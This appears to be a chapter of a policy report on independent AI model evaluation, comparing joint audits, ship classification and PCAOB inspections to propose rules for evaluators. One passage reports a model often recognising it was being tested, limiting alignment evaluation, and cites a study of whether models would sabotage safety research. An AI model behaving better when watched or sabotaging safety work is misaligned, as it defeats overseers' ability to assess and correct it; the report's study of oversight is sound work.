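The rule also needs an exception for emergencies. If Fernhill finds a dangerous flaw in a model that is already in use, and no other organisation knows how to fix it, Fernhill should help. Another evaluator should then test the repair, and Fernhill should not test that safeguard until Orrin has replaced it.

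## Two auditors for one client: joint audits in France and Denmark

A second evaluator could also work alongside the first from the start. Since 1966, French law has required listed companies to hire two audit firms, partly because a company should find it harder to influence two auditors than one.

### How a French joint audit works

*Joint Audit in France* (2022), a guide from the French audit regulator H3C, describes the procedure. Both firms study the whole company, judge where its accounts are most likely to be wrong and decide how large an error would matter. They then divide the detailed checks between them. The regulator presumes that the split is fair if neither firm has more than 60% of the hours and fees, and unfair if one has more than 70%. Each firm then examines the other's procedures, evidence and conclusions, a step called cross-review. The firms discuss the main problems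 together and sign a single opinion. If they can't agree on one, their report gives both views.

Each firm is liable for its own mistakes. But the law treats firms that sign without recording a disagreement as holding the same opinion, so both can be at fault if that opinion is wrong. A victim can then claim the full loss from either firm, which can recover the other firm's share from it. Each auditor therefore has a reason to check the other's work and to put any disagreement in writing.

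*Joint Audit* (Ratzinger-Sakel, Audousset-Coulier and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a joint audit from a double audit, in which two firms each do all the work, and from a dual audit, in which each firm examines different accounts and gives its own opinion. Someone who gives a second opinion only comments on the first auditor's work, without signing the report or sharing liability for it.

Suppose Orrin hires Fernhill and another evaluator, Marlow, to test its model for cyber and biological risks. In a double audit, each evaluator would test for both risks. In a joint audit, Fernhill might test for cyber risks and Marlow for biological ones, and each would then read the other's files. If Fernhill missed that the model can write dangerous malware, Marlow could catch the mistake only by spotting a weakness in Fernhill's files.

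### Evidence from France and Denmark

The best-known success of joint auditing involves the media company Vivendi Universal. In the early 2000s, Arthur Andersen stayed silent about how Vivendi had accounted for a deal involving the broadcaster BSkyB. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues recount that the smaller joint auditor, Salustro Reydel, disclosed the irregularity with the support of the market authorities. The case shows that a second auditor can expose an irregularity that the first leaves unreported, but not how often this happens, because cases where both stay silent may never become public.

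The average effect of joint audits is hard to measure in France because every company that prepares group accounts has had to hire two auditors, which leaves no single audits for comparison. *Assessing France's Joint Audit Requirement* (Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen, 2009) therefore compares different pairs of auditors, and does not show that two auditors are better than one. Companies with one auditor from the Big Four, the largest audit firms, had smaller profit-increasing abnormal accruals than companies with none, and companies with two had the smallest. This suggests that the choice of auditors matters, though companies with less family control and more dispersed ownership were also more likely to choose Big Four firms.

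Comparisons between countries are less favourable to joint audits. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues review a study of matched French and German companies, in which the French companies paid higher fees but didn't get better audits. *Joint Audit*, from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), reports that French companies in 2017 paid 10% to 28% more for audits than British ones, except among the very largest. However, France has other unusual rules, such as fixed six-year terms for auditors, so researchers can't attribute the whole difference to joint audits.

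Denmark required listed companies to have two auditors from 1930 until 2005, so audits there can be compared before and after the requirement ended. *Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit* (Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen, 2017) studied non-financial listed companies from 2002 to 2010. Joint audits cost more but were not significantly associated with abnormal accruals.

This is weaker evidence against joint audits than it seems, because in many Danish joint audits one firm did most of the work. The law didn't say how auditors should divide the work, and in over half of the audits in one survey, one firm received more than 80% of the fees. H3C's *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark* describes the "lunch auditor", who attended a few meetings, read the plan and a summary, and signed. Such cases were apparently not widespread, but people kept using the term. By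 2019, 98% of Danish listed companies had a single auditor. This shows that the companies did not think a second auditor was worth paying for, but audits are mainly meant to protect investors.

A 1993 report found that at a fifth of France's 100 largest companies, both auditors belonged to the same network. The profession's code of conduct then banned such pairs, and the regulator later added the tests for a balanced split.

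### When one auditor relies on the other

Even two separate firms may do less work because they are auditing together. In *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014) modeled mathematically how each auditor can save money by relying on the other's effort. They assumed that a big firm gathers evidence more cheaply than a small one and loses more, through lawsuits and reputational damage, if the accounts are wrong.

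In the model, two big firms together produce evidence as precise as one big firm alone, while a big firm paired with a small one produces less precise evidence. The European Commission had favoured pairing big firms with small ones to give smaller firms experience. The model is theoretical, and it leaves out the possibility that a second auditor speaks up when the first gives in to the client, as happened at Vivendi. But it gives good reason to doubt that a second evaluator automatically adds effort.

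### The British proposal

After the construction company Carillion collapsed, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) proposed joint audits for most of the 350 largest listed companies. Under the proposal in its *Statutory audit services market study* (2019), at least one of the two auditors would have come from outside the Big Four, and each would ordinarily have received at least 30% of the fee. The CMA mainly wanted more competition, and it expected the immediate effect on the quality of individual audits to be neutral at worst.

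Most respondents to a government consultation opposed the plan, according to the business department's summary, *Market Study on Statutory Audit Services* (BEIS, 2021). They feared that problems would go unnoticed when two firms divided the work, asked who would settle disagreements, and expected higher costs. The CMA had already responded to the first objection, noting that French regulators and audit committee chairs did not share it. KPMG had also cited frauds at BCCI and Parmalat as failures of joint auditing, but the CMA replied that the auditors in those cases had neither checked each other's work nor shared liability.

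In 2022 the government chose a milder "managed shared audit". Companies would have had to appoint a smaller firm as their only group auditor or give one a meaningful share of their subsidiaries' audits, according to *More PIEs in the ARGA*, a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. The government never passed this into law. In January 2026 the responsible minister, McDougall (2026), told a parliamentary committee that the government would not even consult on its remaining audit reforms, citing costs to business, better auditing since Carillion and a lack of parliamentary time. Hinks's *Government reneges on audit reform* reports that shared audits had dropped out of the discussion long before then. Britain therefore never tested whether joint audits work.

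### How much a second evaluator adds

Suppose Orrin's model has a dangerous flaw, and Fernhill and Marlow each have a 0.6 probability of finding and reporting it. If their results are independent, both fail with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so at least one reports the flaw with probability 0.84. That is 0.24 higher than with one evaluator.

The gain shrinks if they tend to miss the same flaws. For two evaluators who each succeed with probability $p$, and whose successes have correlation $\rho$, the chance that at least one reports the flaw is

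$$P = p + p(1-p)(1-\rho)$$

With $p = 0.6$, a correlation of 0.5 halves the gain from adding a second evaluator, so $P$ is 0.72. With a correlation of 1, the second evaluator adds nothing. The table shows how sharing methods, funding or access could produce such correlations. The figures are invented, and in every row a single evaluator would succeed with probability 0.6.

| What evaluators share | Assumption | Two evaluators | Ten evaluators |
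|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Their results are independent | 0.84 | Over 0.99 |
| Methods | Each catches 90% of the half of flaws that suit its tests, and 30% of the other half | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Funding | Each finds 75% of flaws, but fear of losing the funder silences all of them in a fifth of cases | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Restricted access | A quarter of flaws are where no evaluator may look, and each finds 80% of the rest | 0.72 | 0.75 |

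In this example, adding evaluators eventually makes up for shared methods, because each has some chance of catching even the difficult flaws, but it can't make up for shared funding or restricted access, which limit the result however many evaluators are added. Giving one of the two evaluators full access would help much more. If that evaluator found 80% of flaws everywhere, the pair's chance would rise from 0.72 to 0.92, while eight more evaluators with restricted access would raise it only to 0.75.

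Choosing a second evaluator with different strengths also helps. If Marlow and Fernhill each tended to find the flaws the other missed, each would still succeed with probability 0.6 alone, but together they would reach 0.93. That is higher than the probability for two evaluators whose failures are independent, because Marlow and Fernhill would rarely fail together.

Dividing the work gives no such gain. If Fernhill tests only for cyber risks and Marlow only for biological ones, a flaw of either kind still has a 0.6 chance of being found. Cross-review that caught a quarter of the missed flaws would raise this to 0.7. A full double audit could easily lose its benefit if each evaluator worked less hard because it relied on the other. If each one's chance of finding a flaw fell to 0.37, the two together would do no better than one evaluator working properly.

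### Several evaluators, one AI model

Developers often hire several evaluators to cover more risks, but this does not ensure that more than one checks each risk. Of the evaluators OpenAI listed for o3, two covered cyber capabilities and two covered autonomy, but only one looked for scheming and only one tested chemical and biological capabilities. Even two evaluators covering the same broad risk may have tested different abilities. Brundage and colleagues recommend consortia and subcontracting for audits that need more expertise than one organisation has. This is sensible, but a consortium of specialists may still have only one member checking each risk.

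METR and the other reviewers of gpt-oss all examined the same work, which gave some redundancy. But OpenAI set the scope, so none of them could have examined an important question that fell outside it.

A model that recognises tests and behaves better during them can create a shared blind spot. Apollo Research received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, according to Anthropic's report on the model, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in its preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, according to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*.

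Anthropic (2026) had conducted its own broad alignment assessment of Opus 4.6, so it and Apollo both examined the same risk, but they disagreed about how much the tests could reveal. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary that agrees with Anthropic for now, Anthropic did not think the model's awareness of being tested was distorting its results much. Anthropic alone decided when to release the model, so it settled the disagreement in practice by releasing it in February, at most five weeks after Apollo first had access.

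A third evaluator using similar tests would not have helped much, because Opus 4.6 can often recognise tests even when it doesn't mention them. Measuring how well a model can tell tests from real use would be more useful. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did this for four models in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, and also tested whether the models would sabotage safety research. Readers can use such measurements to judge when several reassuring results may share the same weakness.

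### What to do when evaluators disagree

The clearest published disagreements in AI testing are between evaluators and developers, such as METR's dispute with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold. Disagreements between two outside evaluators are harder to identify. The Frontier Model Forum notes that, without technical standards, evaluators design their tests differently and their results are hard to compare. It also reports that repeating a test often reveals errors in the original or shows that small changes in a prompt alter the result. Two evaluators who disagree should therefore start by running each other's tests on the same version of the model.

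If one evaluator gets a model to complete a dangerous task and the other can't, the successful result should normally count for more, provided the second evaluator can reproduce it. The second evaluator may have failed only because it used worse prompts. Disagreements about a model's intentions are harder to settle, and treating every alarm as correct would mean acting on more false alarms. If each evaluator wrongly reports a flaw 10% of the time, two independent evaluators will raise at least one false alarm 19% of the time.

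A joint report that included only findings both evaluators accepted could be less likely to reveal a flaw than a report by one evaluator. In the example with independent evaluators, both would find and report the flaw with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, compared with 0.6 for one evaluator alone. For the most serious risks, two separate evaluations of the same question would be better than a French-style division of work. The evaluators should write down their conclusions before seeing each other's and publish any remaining disagreement, so that the developer can't quote only the more favourable report.

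## Ship classification societies: inspectors chosen and paid by shipowners

A developer that dislikes an evaluator's findings can hire a different evaluator for its next model without passing those findings on. Shipowners have long had the same option with classification societies, the private organisations that set technical rules for ships and inspect them. Owners have always kept this choice, but shipping's safeguards are meant to ensure that the next society learns of a ship's known defects and that port officials inspect the ship as well.

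### What a class certificate does

Classification began in the eighteenth century because insurers wanted reliable information about ships. Smeele and Stevens explain in *Classification societies and the public interest* that the certificates soon proved useful to others. Today charterers, banks and buyers of second-hand ships also consult them. The early societies graded ships, but now a ship is usually either in class or out, according to *Classification societies* (2022) by the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS). IACS members class more than 90% of the world's merchant tonnage.

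Surveyors normally visit a ship every year and examine it most thoroughly every fifth year, when they go inside the tanks and measure the thickness of the steel with ultrasound. If they find a problem, the society can impose a "condition of class", a repair or check that the owner must complete by a set date. Under IACS's *Procedure for Suspension and Reinstatement or Withdrawal of Class* (2019), a ship can lose its class if the owner misses the date, and the society notifies the flag state, the country where the ship is registered.

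Flag states must enforce international safety and pollution rules on their ships, but many lack the inspectors to do it. They delegate the work to the same classification societies, which IACS (2024) describes as acting on the flag state's behalf. A surveyor typically does the classification survey and the state's legal checks in one visit, and the owner pays. An owner who changes society can therefore also change who carries out the legal checks.

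Class hopping means moving a ship to a more lenient society, much as companies shop for audit opinions. About 50 societies compete for owners' fees, and an owner who uses a strict one may have to pay for repairs and lose income while the ship is in the yard. Insurance creates some pressure against this. The University of Greenwich notes that owners of substandard ships tend to avoid the best societies, which often affects the type or cost of their insurance. Owners of sound ships therefore have a reason to choose a strict society, but owners of the worst ships gain most from a lenient one.

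Port inspectors also consider a ship's flag and society when deciding which ships to check, so an owner might change both to avoid attention. Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping*, tested this with six years of inspection records on 7,500 ships. They estimated the chances of changing flag and of changing society in a single model, since an owner may do both for the same reason. Ships in relatively bad condition and ships that had changed before were more likely to change.

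That pattern fits class hopping but does not prove it. Worn-out ships often change owners, for instance, and a new owner may prefer the society that classes the rest of its fleet. A change of society also does not show that the new society was more lenient.

### The *Erika*

The *Erika* was a tanker built in 1975, registered in Malta and classed by the Italian society RINA. On 11 December 1999 it was carrying 30,884 tonnes of heavy fuel oil from Dunkirk to Livorno when its structure failed in bad weather in the Bay of Biscay. It sank the next day, and the oil reached several hundred kilometres of French coast, according to the CMI Database, a collection of maritime rulings.

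RINA had surveyed the ship that year. Its own inquiry blamed a small structural failure or leak low in the hull, followed by cracking, as MarineLink's *RINA Says Hull Crack Caused Erika's Doom* (2000) reported. But experts appointed by the French courts concluded that severe corrosion in two ballast tanks had made the collapse inevitable, and that RINA should have detected the corrosion in the 1999 surveys, according to a summary by the insurer ITIC.

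The oil company Total, which had chartered the *Erika*, had its own vetting procedure. The French courts found that a proper check would have shown that the ship was unfit for the Atlantic in stormy periods. Neither Total nor the classification society stopped the voyage, although both could have.

French courts convicted RINA of causing pollution, together with Total and the heads of the companies that owned and managed the ship. In September 2012 France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, upheld RINA's conviction and civil liability. The courts awarded €203.8 million in damages, including €4.3 million for purely ecological harm, according to the IOPC Funds (2019), which compensate victims of oil spills. The defendants were jointly liable, so a claimant could pursue any of them for the full sum. RINA had by then paid about €30 million.

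### The *Prestige*

The *Prestige*, a tanker launched in 1976, was not a case of class hopping. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), a non-profit society, classed it for its whole working life. The Second Circuit's *Reino de España v. American Bureau of Shipping* (2012), the ruling of a federal appeals court in New York, records a series of warnings and missed chances:

- In 1997 the *Prestige* was on an internal ABS watch list of ships that port authorities had detained several times.
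- In 1998 a surveyor recommended downgrading the recorded condition of some ballast tanks so that they would be examined every year. ABS did not do so.
- In February 2000, after the *Erika* sank, ABS proposed stricter rules for old tankers to the other leading societies. It also announced a review of the records of 900 ships more than 20 years old, but never carried it out in any meaningful way.
- In April and May 2001 the *Prestige* had its five-yearly survey in China, with no more than one surveyor present at a time. A rule requiring two took effect six weeks after the survey ended. ABS headquarters renewed the certificate after reading a summary of the steel measurements, not the full report.
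- In October 2001, after another of its tankers nearly broke up, ABS concluded that surveyors should inspect tanks used for both cargo and ballast every year. The change was not in force by the ship's last annual survey.
- In May 2002 the *Prestige* passed that survey. The surveyor did not inspect the tank where the hull later began to fail.

The structure gave way on 13 November 2002, and the ship sank six days later, 140 miles off the Spanish coast. Spain sued ABS for more than $1 billion, according to the Southern District of New York's ruling in *Reino De Espana v. Bureau of Shipping, et al* (2010).

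The trial court held that ABS owed Spain no duty of care. The appeals court left that question open and ruled against Spain on the evidence. Spain had conceded that societies should not be liable for ordinary negligence, so it had to show recklessness, meaning that ABS had disregarded an obvious and unjustifiably high risk. The judges thought that being slow to adopt safer rules was not reckless. One of ABS's proposals would have required computer modelling of metal fatigue, but no society then used such modelling when surveying existing ships, which counted strongly in ABS's favour.

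The French courts held RINA liable for negligence, while the American court looked for something worse than negligence, so the two outcomes do not show that ABS did better work than RINA. The *Prestige* case shows that keeping a ship with one reputable society is not enough. ABS wanted the leading societies to tighten their rules jointly, and it put none of its proposals into effect alone. The court did not explain why, but a society that was alone in demanding expensive extra work would have risked losing customers. An AI evaluator that insisted on longer tests than its competitors would face the same risk.

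### Defects that follow the ship

IACS's *Procedure for Transfer of Class* (2021) deals with hopping directly. When an owner asks to change society, the transfer goes through these steps:

1. The owner authorises the new society to obtain the ship's record, and the new society notifies the old one within two working days.
2. The old society has two working days to send a list of overdue surveys and conditions of class with their deadlines. Within a month it must also make its survey records available, including measurements of the steel.
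3. The new society may not issue even an interim certificate until all overdue work is complete. If the ship is less than 15 years old, the new society can check the work itself. If the ship is older, the old society must do it.
4. The flag state gets three working days to give further instructions before the new society issues the certificate.
5. Repairs that are not yet due keep their original deadlines.

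The 15-year rule is the strongest part because the owner of an old ship can leave a strict society only after completing every overdue repair to that society's satisfaction.

The rules have gaps. They bind only societies that are subject to checks under IACS's quality scheme, so an owner can still look for a society outside the scheme. The International Maritime Organization's *Guidelines for Administrations to Ensure the Adequacy of Transfer of Class-Related Matters* partly close this gap by applying the same principle to any society that works for a flag state. If the old society does not answer within three working days, the new one may rely on the old society's survey status as supplied by the owner, who has an interest in what it contains.

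A more basic problem is that the transfer rules don't catch defects the first society never recorded, because these never become overdue repairs. If RINA's surveyors missed the corrosion on the *Erika*, they had no repair to pass on. There is also no repair to pass on when a society overrules a warning, such as the 1998 recommendation about the *Prestige*. The rules therefore help when an owner wants to escape a strict inspector, but do little if the first inspector was lenient.

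### Audits and penalties for the societies

Other checks apply to the societies themselves. IACS's *Members Certificates* lists three documents for each member: a statement of compliance with the association's quality scheme, a certificate under ISO 9001 (the general standard for quality management), and a factual statement from an international review body. In the European Union, Regulation 391/2009 governs which societies may inspect ships for member states, and the European Commission can fine a society or withdraw its recognition. IACS cites the same regulation as the source of the three days flag states get during a transfer.

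Kokosalakis, Merika and Syriopoulos (2026), in *Economic Cycles and Regulatory Compliance*, found that port authorities were generally less likely to detain ships classed by IACS members. This may reflect better surveys, but careful owners probably also choose these societies more often. Quality audits are also limited, because they mostly check whether a society follows its procedures. For the *Prestige*, ABS headquarters had a summary reporting that surveyors had taken and reviewed all the required measurements, and an auditor might well have accepted it.

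### Port inspections and published ratings

Port inspections do not depend on the owner's choice of classification society. Under port state control, a country's officials board foreign ships in its harbours, check them against international rules and detain those with serious defects. Mejia, Cariou and Wolff (2010) argue in *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections* that the separation between port state and flag state makes the system credible, and that publishing the results lets shippers and researchers identify dangerous ships.

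European countries and Canada coordinate their inspections through the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, or Paris MoU. Its members record which serious defects were a society's responsibility and publish a rating for each society. IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern* explains that a society needs at least 60 inspections over three years to be rated, and that the ratings feed into each ship's risk profile. A ship classed by a badly rated society is therefore more likely to be inspected. This partly reverses the incentive to hop, because owners who choose a lenient society now risk more inspections.

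In 2025 officials carried out 16,474 inspections, found defects in 60% of them and detained ships in 688, or 4.18%, according to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The detention rate was 2.99% in 2019, but almost 3.9% in 2016 and 2017. More of the serious defects were the societies' responsibility than in earlier years, which the report treats as a measurable decline in quality at some of them. It rated the performance of 11 societies as high, 18 as medium, three as low and none as very low. The decline had not yet changed the overall pattern of ratings, so the ratings may be slow to reveal a problem.

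Some evidence suggests that port inspections matter. *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008) examined 874 repeated inspections and found that ships had 63% fewer reported defects the next time. Some of that drop may be chance, since a ship with an unusually bad result will often do better next time anyway. Among ships under 10,000 gross tons, total losses were seven to nine times higher for those detained in the previous three years, according to research by Nordic marine insurers described in TradeWinds. Detentions thus seem to identify dangerous ships, but this doesn't show how many losses the inspections prevented.

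Some owners avoid port inspections altogether. The Paris MoU warns of substandard ships that pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at a port. Governments can also put pressure on port inspectors. Lloyd's List's *Secret ship inspection deals and certification scams raise safety concerns* reports that some flag states have sought deals with port authorities to keep their substandard ships from being detained.

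### Carrying open findings to the next AI evaluator

AI evaluators could adopt similar transfer rules fairly easily. Suppose an evaluator, Fernhill, gives a developer, Orrin, three months to fix a filter that misses dangerous questions in Swahili, and Orrin then replaces Fernhill with another evaluator, Marlow. Under a rule like IACS's, Fernhill would send Marlow its unresolved findings and test records within days, and Marlow could not give Orrin a clean report while the repair was overdue.

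At present, findings can lapse. For example, no rule requires OpenAI's next evaluator to follow up on the gpt-oss recommendations that METR did not count as implemented. Some probably matter less now because they concerned one set of experiments, but the request for clear criteria for the "High" level is also relevant to later models.

The shipping rule works because an owner needs the new certificate. A ship without class has trouble finding insurance and cargo, but Orrin can release a model without anyone's report, so it could escape its open findings by hiring no evaluator. A neutral body should therefore keep a public register in which each finding stays open until an evaluator has tested the repair. The public entry could give the type of risk and the deadline, while only the next evaluator would receive the prompts that defeat the filter. If Fernhill were slow to respond, Marlow could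 get the record from the register instead of relying on Orrin's version.

For the most serious findings, AI evaluation should also adopt the 15-year rule, requiring the evaluator that found the flaw to confirm the repair. This would stop a lenient successor from closing the finding too easily. It would also give a dismissed evaluator power over its former client, so the rule would need a deadline and a fixed fee. Developers should also be able to appeal findings about a model's intentions, because nobody can remeasure intentions like a corroded plate and a false alarm should not stand forever.

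### Testing a model after its release

The equivalent of a port inspector would be an organisation that can test a released model without the developer's consent. Anyone can already do this when the weights are public. For other models, an evaluator can buy ordinary access, but the developer can close the evaluator's account. A port state can inspect a ship because the ship has entered its territory. Similarly, a country could require developers to give government-appointed testers access to a model as a condition of selling it there.

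These testers should sometimes use ordinary accounts that the developer cannot recognise. They would then test the product that customers get, with its usual safeguards, and the developer would have no chance to prepare. If they found a serious flaw, the authorities could suspend sales until the developer repaired it. That would work for a model running on the developer's own servers, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

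Post-release testing would also miss models that developers use only internally, just as port inspections miss ships that never call at a port. These models, however, may include a developer's most capable systems. To test them, inspectors would need a legal right to enter the company.

Published ratings would be harder to copy for AI evaluators because there are too few evaluations. METR's list of evaluation reports contains 15, a quarter of the 60 inspections the Paris MoU requires before it rates a society. An evaluator that misses a serious flaw in one evaluation out of ten, on average, would have a 21% chance of a spotless record after 15 evaluations, compared with 0.2% after 60, even if every miss were later discovered. In practice many misses would never be discovered, so a spotless record would be even weaker evidence of reliability.

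In shipping, accidents make up for some of this. Investigators traced the loss of the *Erika* to corrosion in particular tanks and asked why RINA's surveyors had not found it. But even in shipping, Mejia and colleagues note that it is hard to link accidents to earlier inspections, or to recognise the accidents that an inspection prevented. It would be harder still in AI. If a model helped someone plan an attack, the police might never learn that a model was involved, let alone which evaluator had tested it. Regulators would therefore need Gujarat-style random back-checks even when nothing seems to have gone wrong.

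## Accrediting evaluators and inspecting their work

Back-checks show whether someone else can reproduce an evaluator's results by repeating the tests. A regulator can also accredit the organisation, certify its staff, or inspect its finished work. These checks are easy to confuse, but each shows something different.

Suppose Fernhill, an evaluator, tests whether models made by Orrin, a developer, can help with cyberattacks. Accreditation would show that Fernhill has suitable staff, methods and rules on conflicts of interest. A personal certificate would show that one of its engineers had passed an exam. Neither would show whether Fernhill tested Orrin's latest model properly. An inspector would have to read Fernhill's files to find that out. In Gujarat, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, yet false reports remained common.

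### The international accreditation chain

Most countries have a national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain. Its assessors examine an organisation's records, watch its staff at work and decide whether it meets the relevant international standard. They return periodically and can withdraw the accreditation. Accreditation bodies must meet a standard of their own, ISO/IEC 17011, and assessors from other countries' accreditation bodies check that they do. Bodies that pass these peer reviews recognise one another's decisions, so a laboratory accredited in Britain does not normally need a second accreditation in Japan.

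| Standard | Organisations it covers | Possible equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | An evaluator that runs a fixed set of hacking tasks |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies, which often rely on professional judgment | An evaluator that examines a developer's safeguards |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | A body that certifies that a model meets a published standard |
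| ISO/IEC 17024 | Certifiers of individuals | A body that runs an exam for evaluators' staff |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems | A body that checks a developer's risk procedures |

Accreditation covers particular activities. A laboratory may be accredited to measure lead in water but not bacteria, and an evaluator accredited for hacking tasks would need a separate assessment to be accredited for deception tests. ISO/IEC 17025 also requires laboratories to show that their methods suit the purpose and to evaluate the uncertainty of their measurements. An evaluator could do this for hacking tasks by running them many times on several models, but there is no settled way to do it for tests for scheming.

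ISO/IEC 42006, an AI-specific standard published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify companies' AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. A management system is the set of policies, risk assessments and responsibilities a company uses to control its work. ISO/IEC 42006 does not cover model testing. Brown points out that a company can have excellent governance documents and still release a hiring model that produces biased results, which an audit of its management system would not catch. Orrin could likewise hold a valid certificate while its model helped people build weapons.

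### How American inspectors re-examine audits

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the auditors of listed companies. It inspects firms with at least 100 such clients every year and the rest at least every three years.

*2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (PCAOB, 2026) shows how the PCAOB chooses what to examine. Inspectors reviewed 64 of Deloitte's audits. They picked 48 mainly because the risk of error seemed high, and 12 at random so that the firm could not predict the whole selection. A specialist team chose the other four to study current concerns, such as audit work outsourced to offshore centres. The inspectors read only part of each file, usually the most difficult areas.

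Inspectors found serious deficiencies in three audits, all from the group chosen for risk. A serious deficiency means the auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. In one audit of a consumer goods company, Deloitte had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices that some business units used to record revenue, and one of its samples was too small. The company's accounts may still have been correct. Inspectors often cannot tell, because they see the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures but not the company's books.

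The PCAOB publishes these findings without naming the client. By law it must keep criticisms of a firm's quality control private for 12 months, and it can publish them only if the firm has not fixed the problems by then. This gives firms a good reason to fix the problems, but companies choosing an auditor may never learn about them.

### Whether inspections improve audits

The effect of inspections is hard to measure in the United States because every auditor of a listed company is subject to them. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign companies listed there, because some of their governments barred the PCAOB from inspecting local auditors. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect gave more going-concern warnings, reported more material weaknesses in companies' financial controls and allowed less earnings management than those it could not.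 The two groups did not observably differ before the inspection regime began, so the inspected auditors were probably not just better to start with. Countries that kept inspectors out may still have changed in other ways over the period, which could explain some of the difference.

The benefits also reached audits that the PCAOB did not oversee. In *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017) studied foreign auditors' clients that were not listed in the United States, across 55 countries. Audits of these companies improved after the auditor's first PCAOB inspection, which suggests that firms changed their general habits as well as their work on the audits they expected inspectors to review.

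DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, compared American audit firms by how harshly inspectors had criticised them. They used 13,933 audit reports on companies' financial controls from 2010 to 2013, and allowed for lasting differences between firms and for changes affecting all firms in a given year. Auditors were more likely to report that a client's controls were inadequate after a more critical inspection. The predicted probability rose from 2.0% after a mild inspection report (the 10th percentile for deficiencies) to 5.2% after a harsh one (the 90th percentile).

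The extra warnings seem to reflect more thorough auditing rather than caution meant to please the inspectors. They went to companies whose accounts were misstated, and audit fees rose at the larger firms, which is consistent with more work. The inspectors had also criticised poor testing, never the failure to issue a warning, so issuing more warnings would not have satisfied them.

Investors seem to value inspections too. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) relied on inspections having started at different times for different companies. According to DeFond and Lennox, it found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings after their auditors had been inspected. The evidence for inspections is stronger than the evidence for rotation or joint audits, because studies with quite different designs reach similar conclusions.

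Inspections work less well when auditors can guess which files inspectors will choose. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* examines the checks that audit firms run on their own staff. These checks are often predictable, and teams put extra effort into the audits the firm later selects. After a good rating, they return to their previous level of effort.

### What deficiency rates can and cannot show

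*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies has fallen sharply at the six largest American firms.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
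| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Either better audits or more lenient inspectors could produce this pattern. Changes in how strictly inspectors review audits have moved the rate before. Between 2010 and 2013, the average share of inspected Big Four audits with deficiencies in the testing of financial controls rose from about 4% to 33%. DeFond and Lennox attribute the rise to inspectors examining this work more closely.

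The CLS Blue Sky Blog post *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) suggests that the reverse happened in 2025. The Big Four's combined rate was 8%, while the earlier trend implied 14% to 17%. The post puts the odds of such a fall by chance at 1 in 14,000, and says that the PCAOB's board or the SEC, which oversees it, may have removed findings after firms objected. Firms have 30 days to challenge a draft report, and the four final reports were dated up to nine weeks apart.

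The author admits this is speculation. The calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it cannot show whether audits improved or inspectors changed how they worked. EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The numbers of Deloitte audits selected by risk and at random did not change from 2024 to 2025, so a shift towards random selection does not explain that firm's improvement. Outsiders cannot settle the question because the law keeps drafts and firms' challenges secret.

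### Sanctions and political pressure

The PCAOB can fine auditors, bar individuals and revoke the registration a firm needs to audit listed companies. In 2025 it completed 33 cases about audits and imposed $17.6 million in penalties, half the 2024 total, according to Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*. About one in five sanctioned firms lost their registration, some temporarily. Only five of the 33 cases came after the chair, Erica Williams, left in July, and they accounted for less than 2% of the penalties.

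Her departure came during a broader attack on the board. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. CLS Blue Sky Blog reports that the SEC replaced all but one of the board's members and required it to cut staff substantially. The 2026 budget was nearly 10% smaller than the previous one, according to the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget* (2025), though the board had already been spending less than planned.

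The PCAOB has since approved a strategy running to 2030 and a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). Under the July draft of the strategy (PCAOB, 2026, *Draft 2026-2030 Strategic Plan Goals and Objectives*), inspections would focus on firms' quality control systems, supplemented by reviews of individual audits. That could find the causes of repeated mistakes, but it would move the PCAOB closer to auditing management systems, which has the weakness Brown describes. The board has also proposed dropping a rule requiring the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

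### First steps towards accreditation in AI

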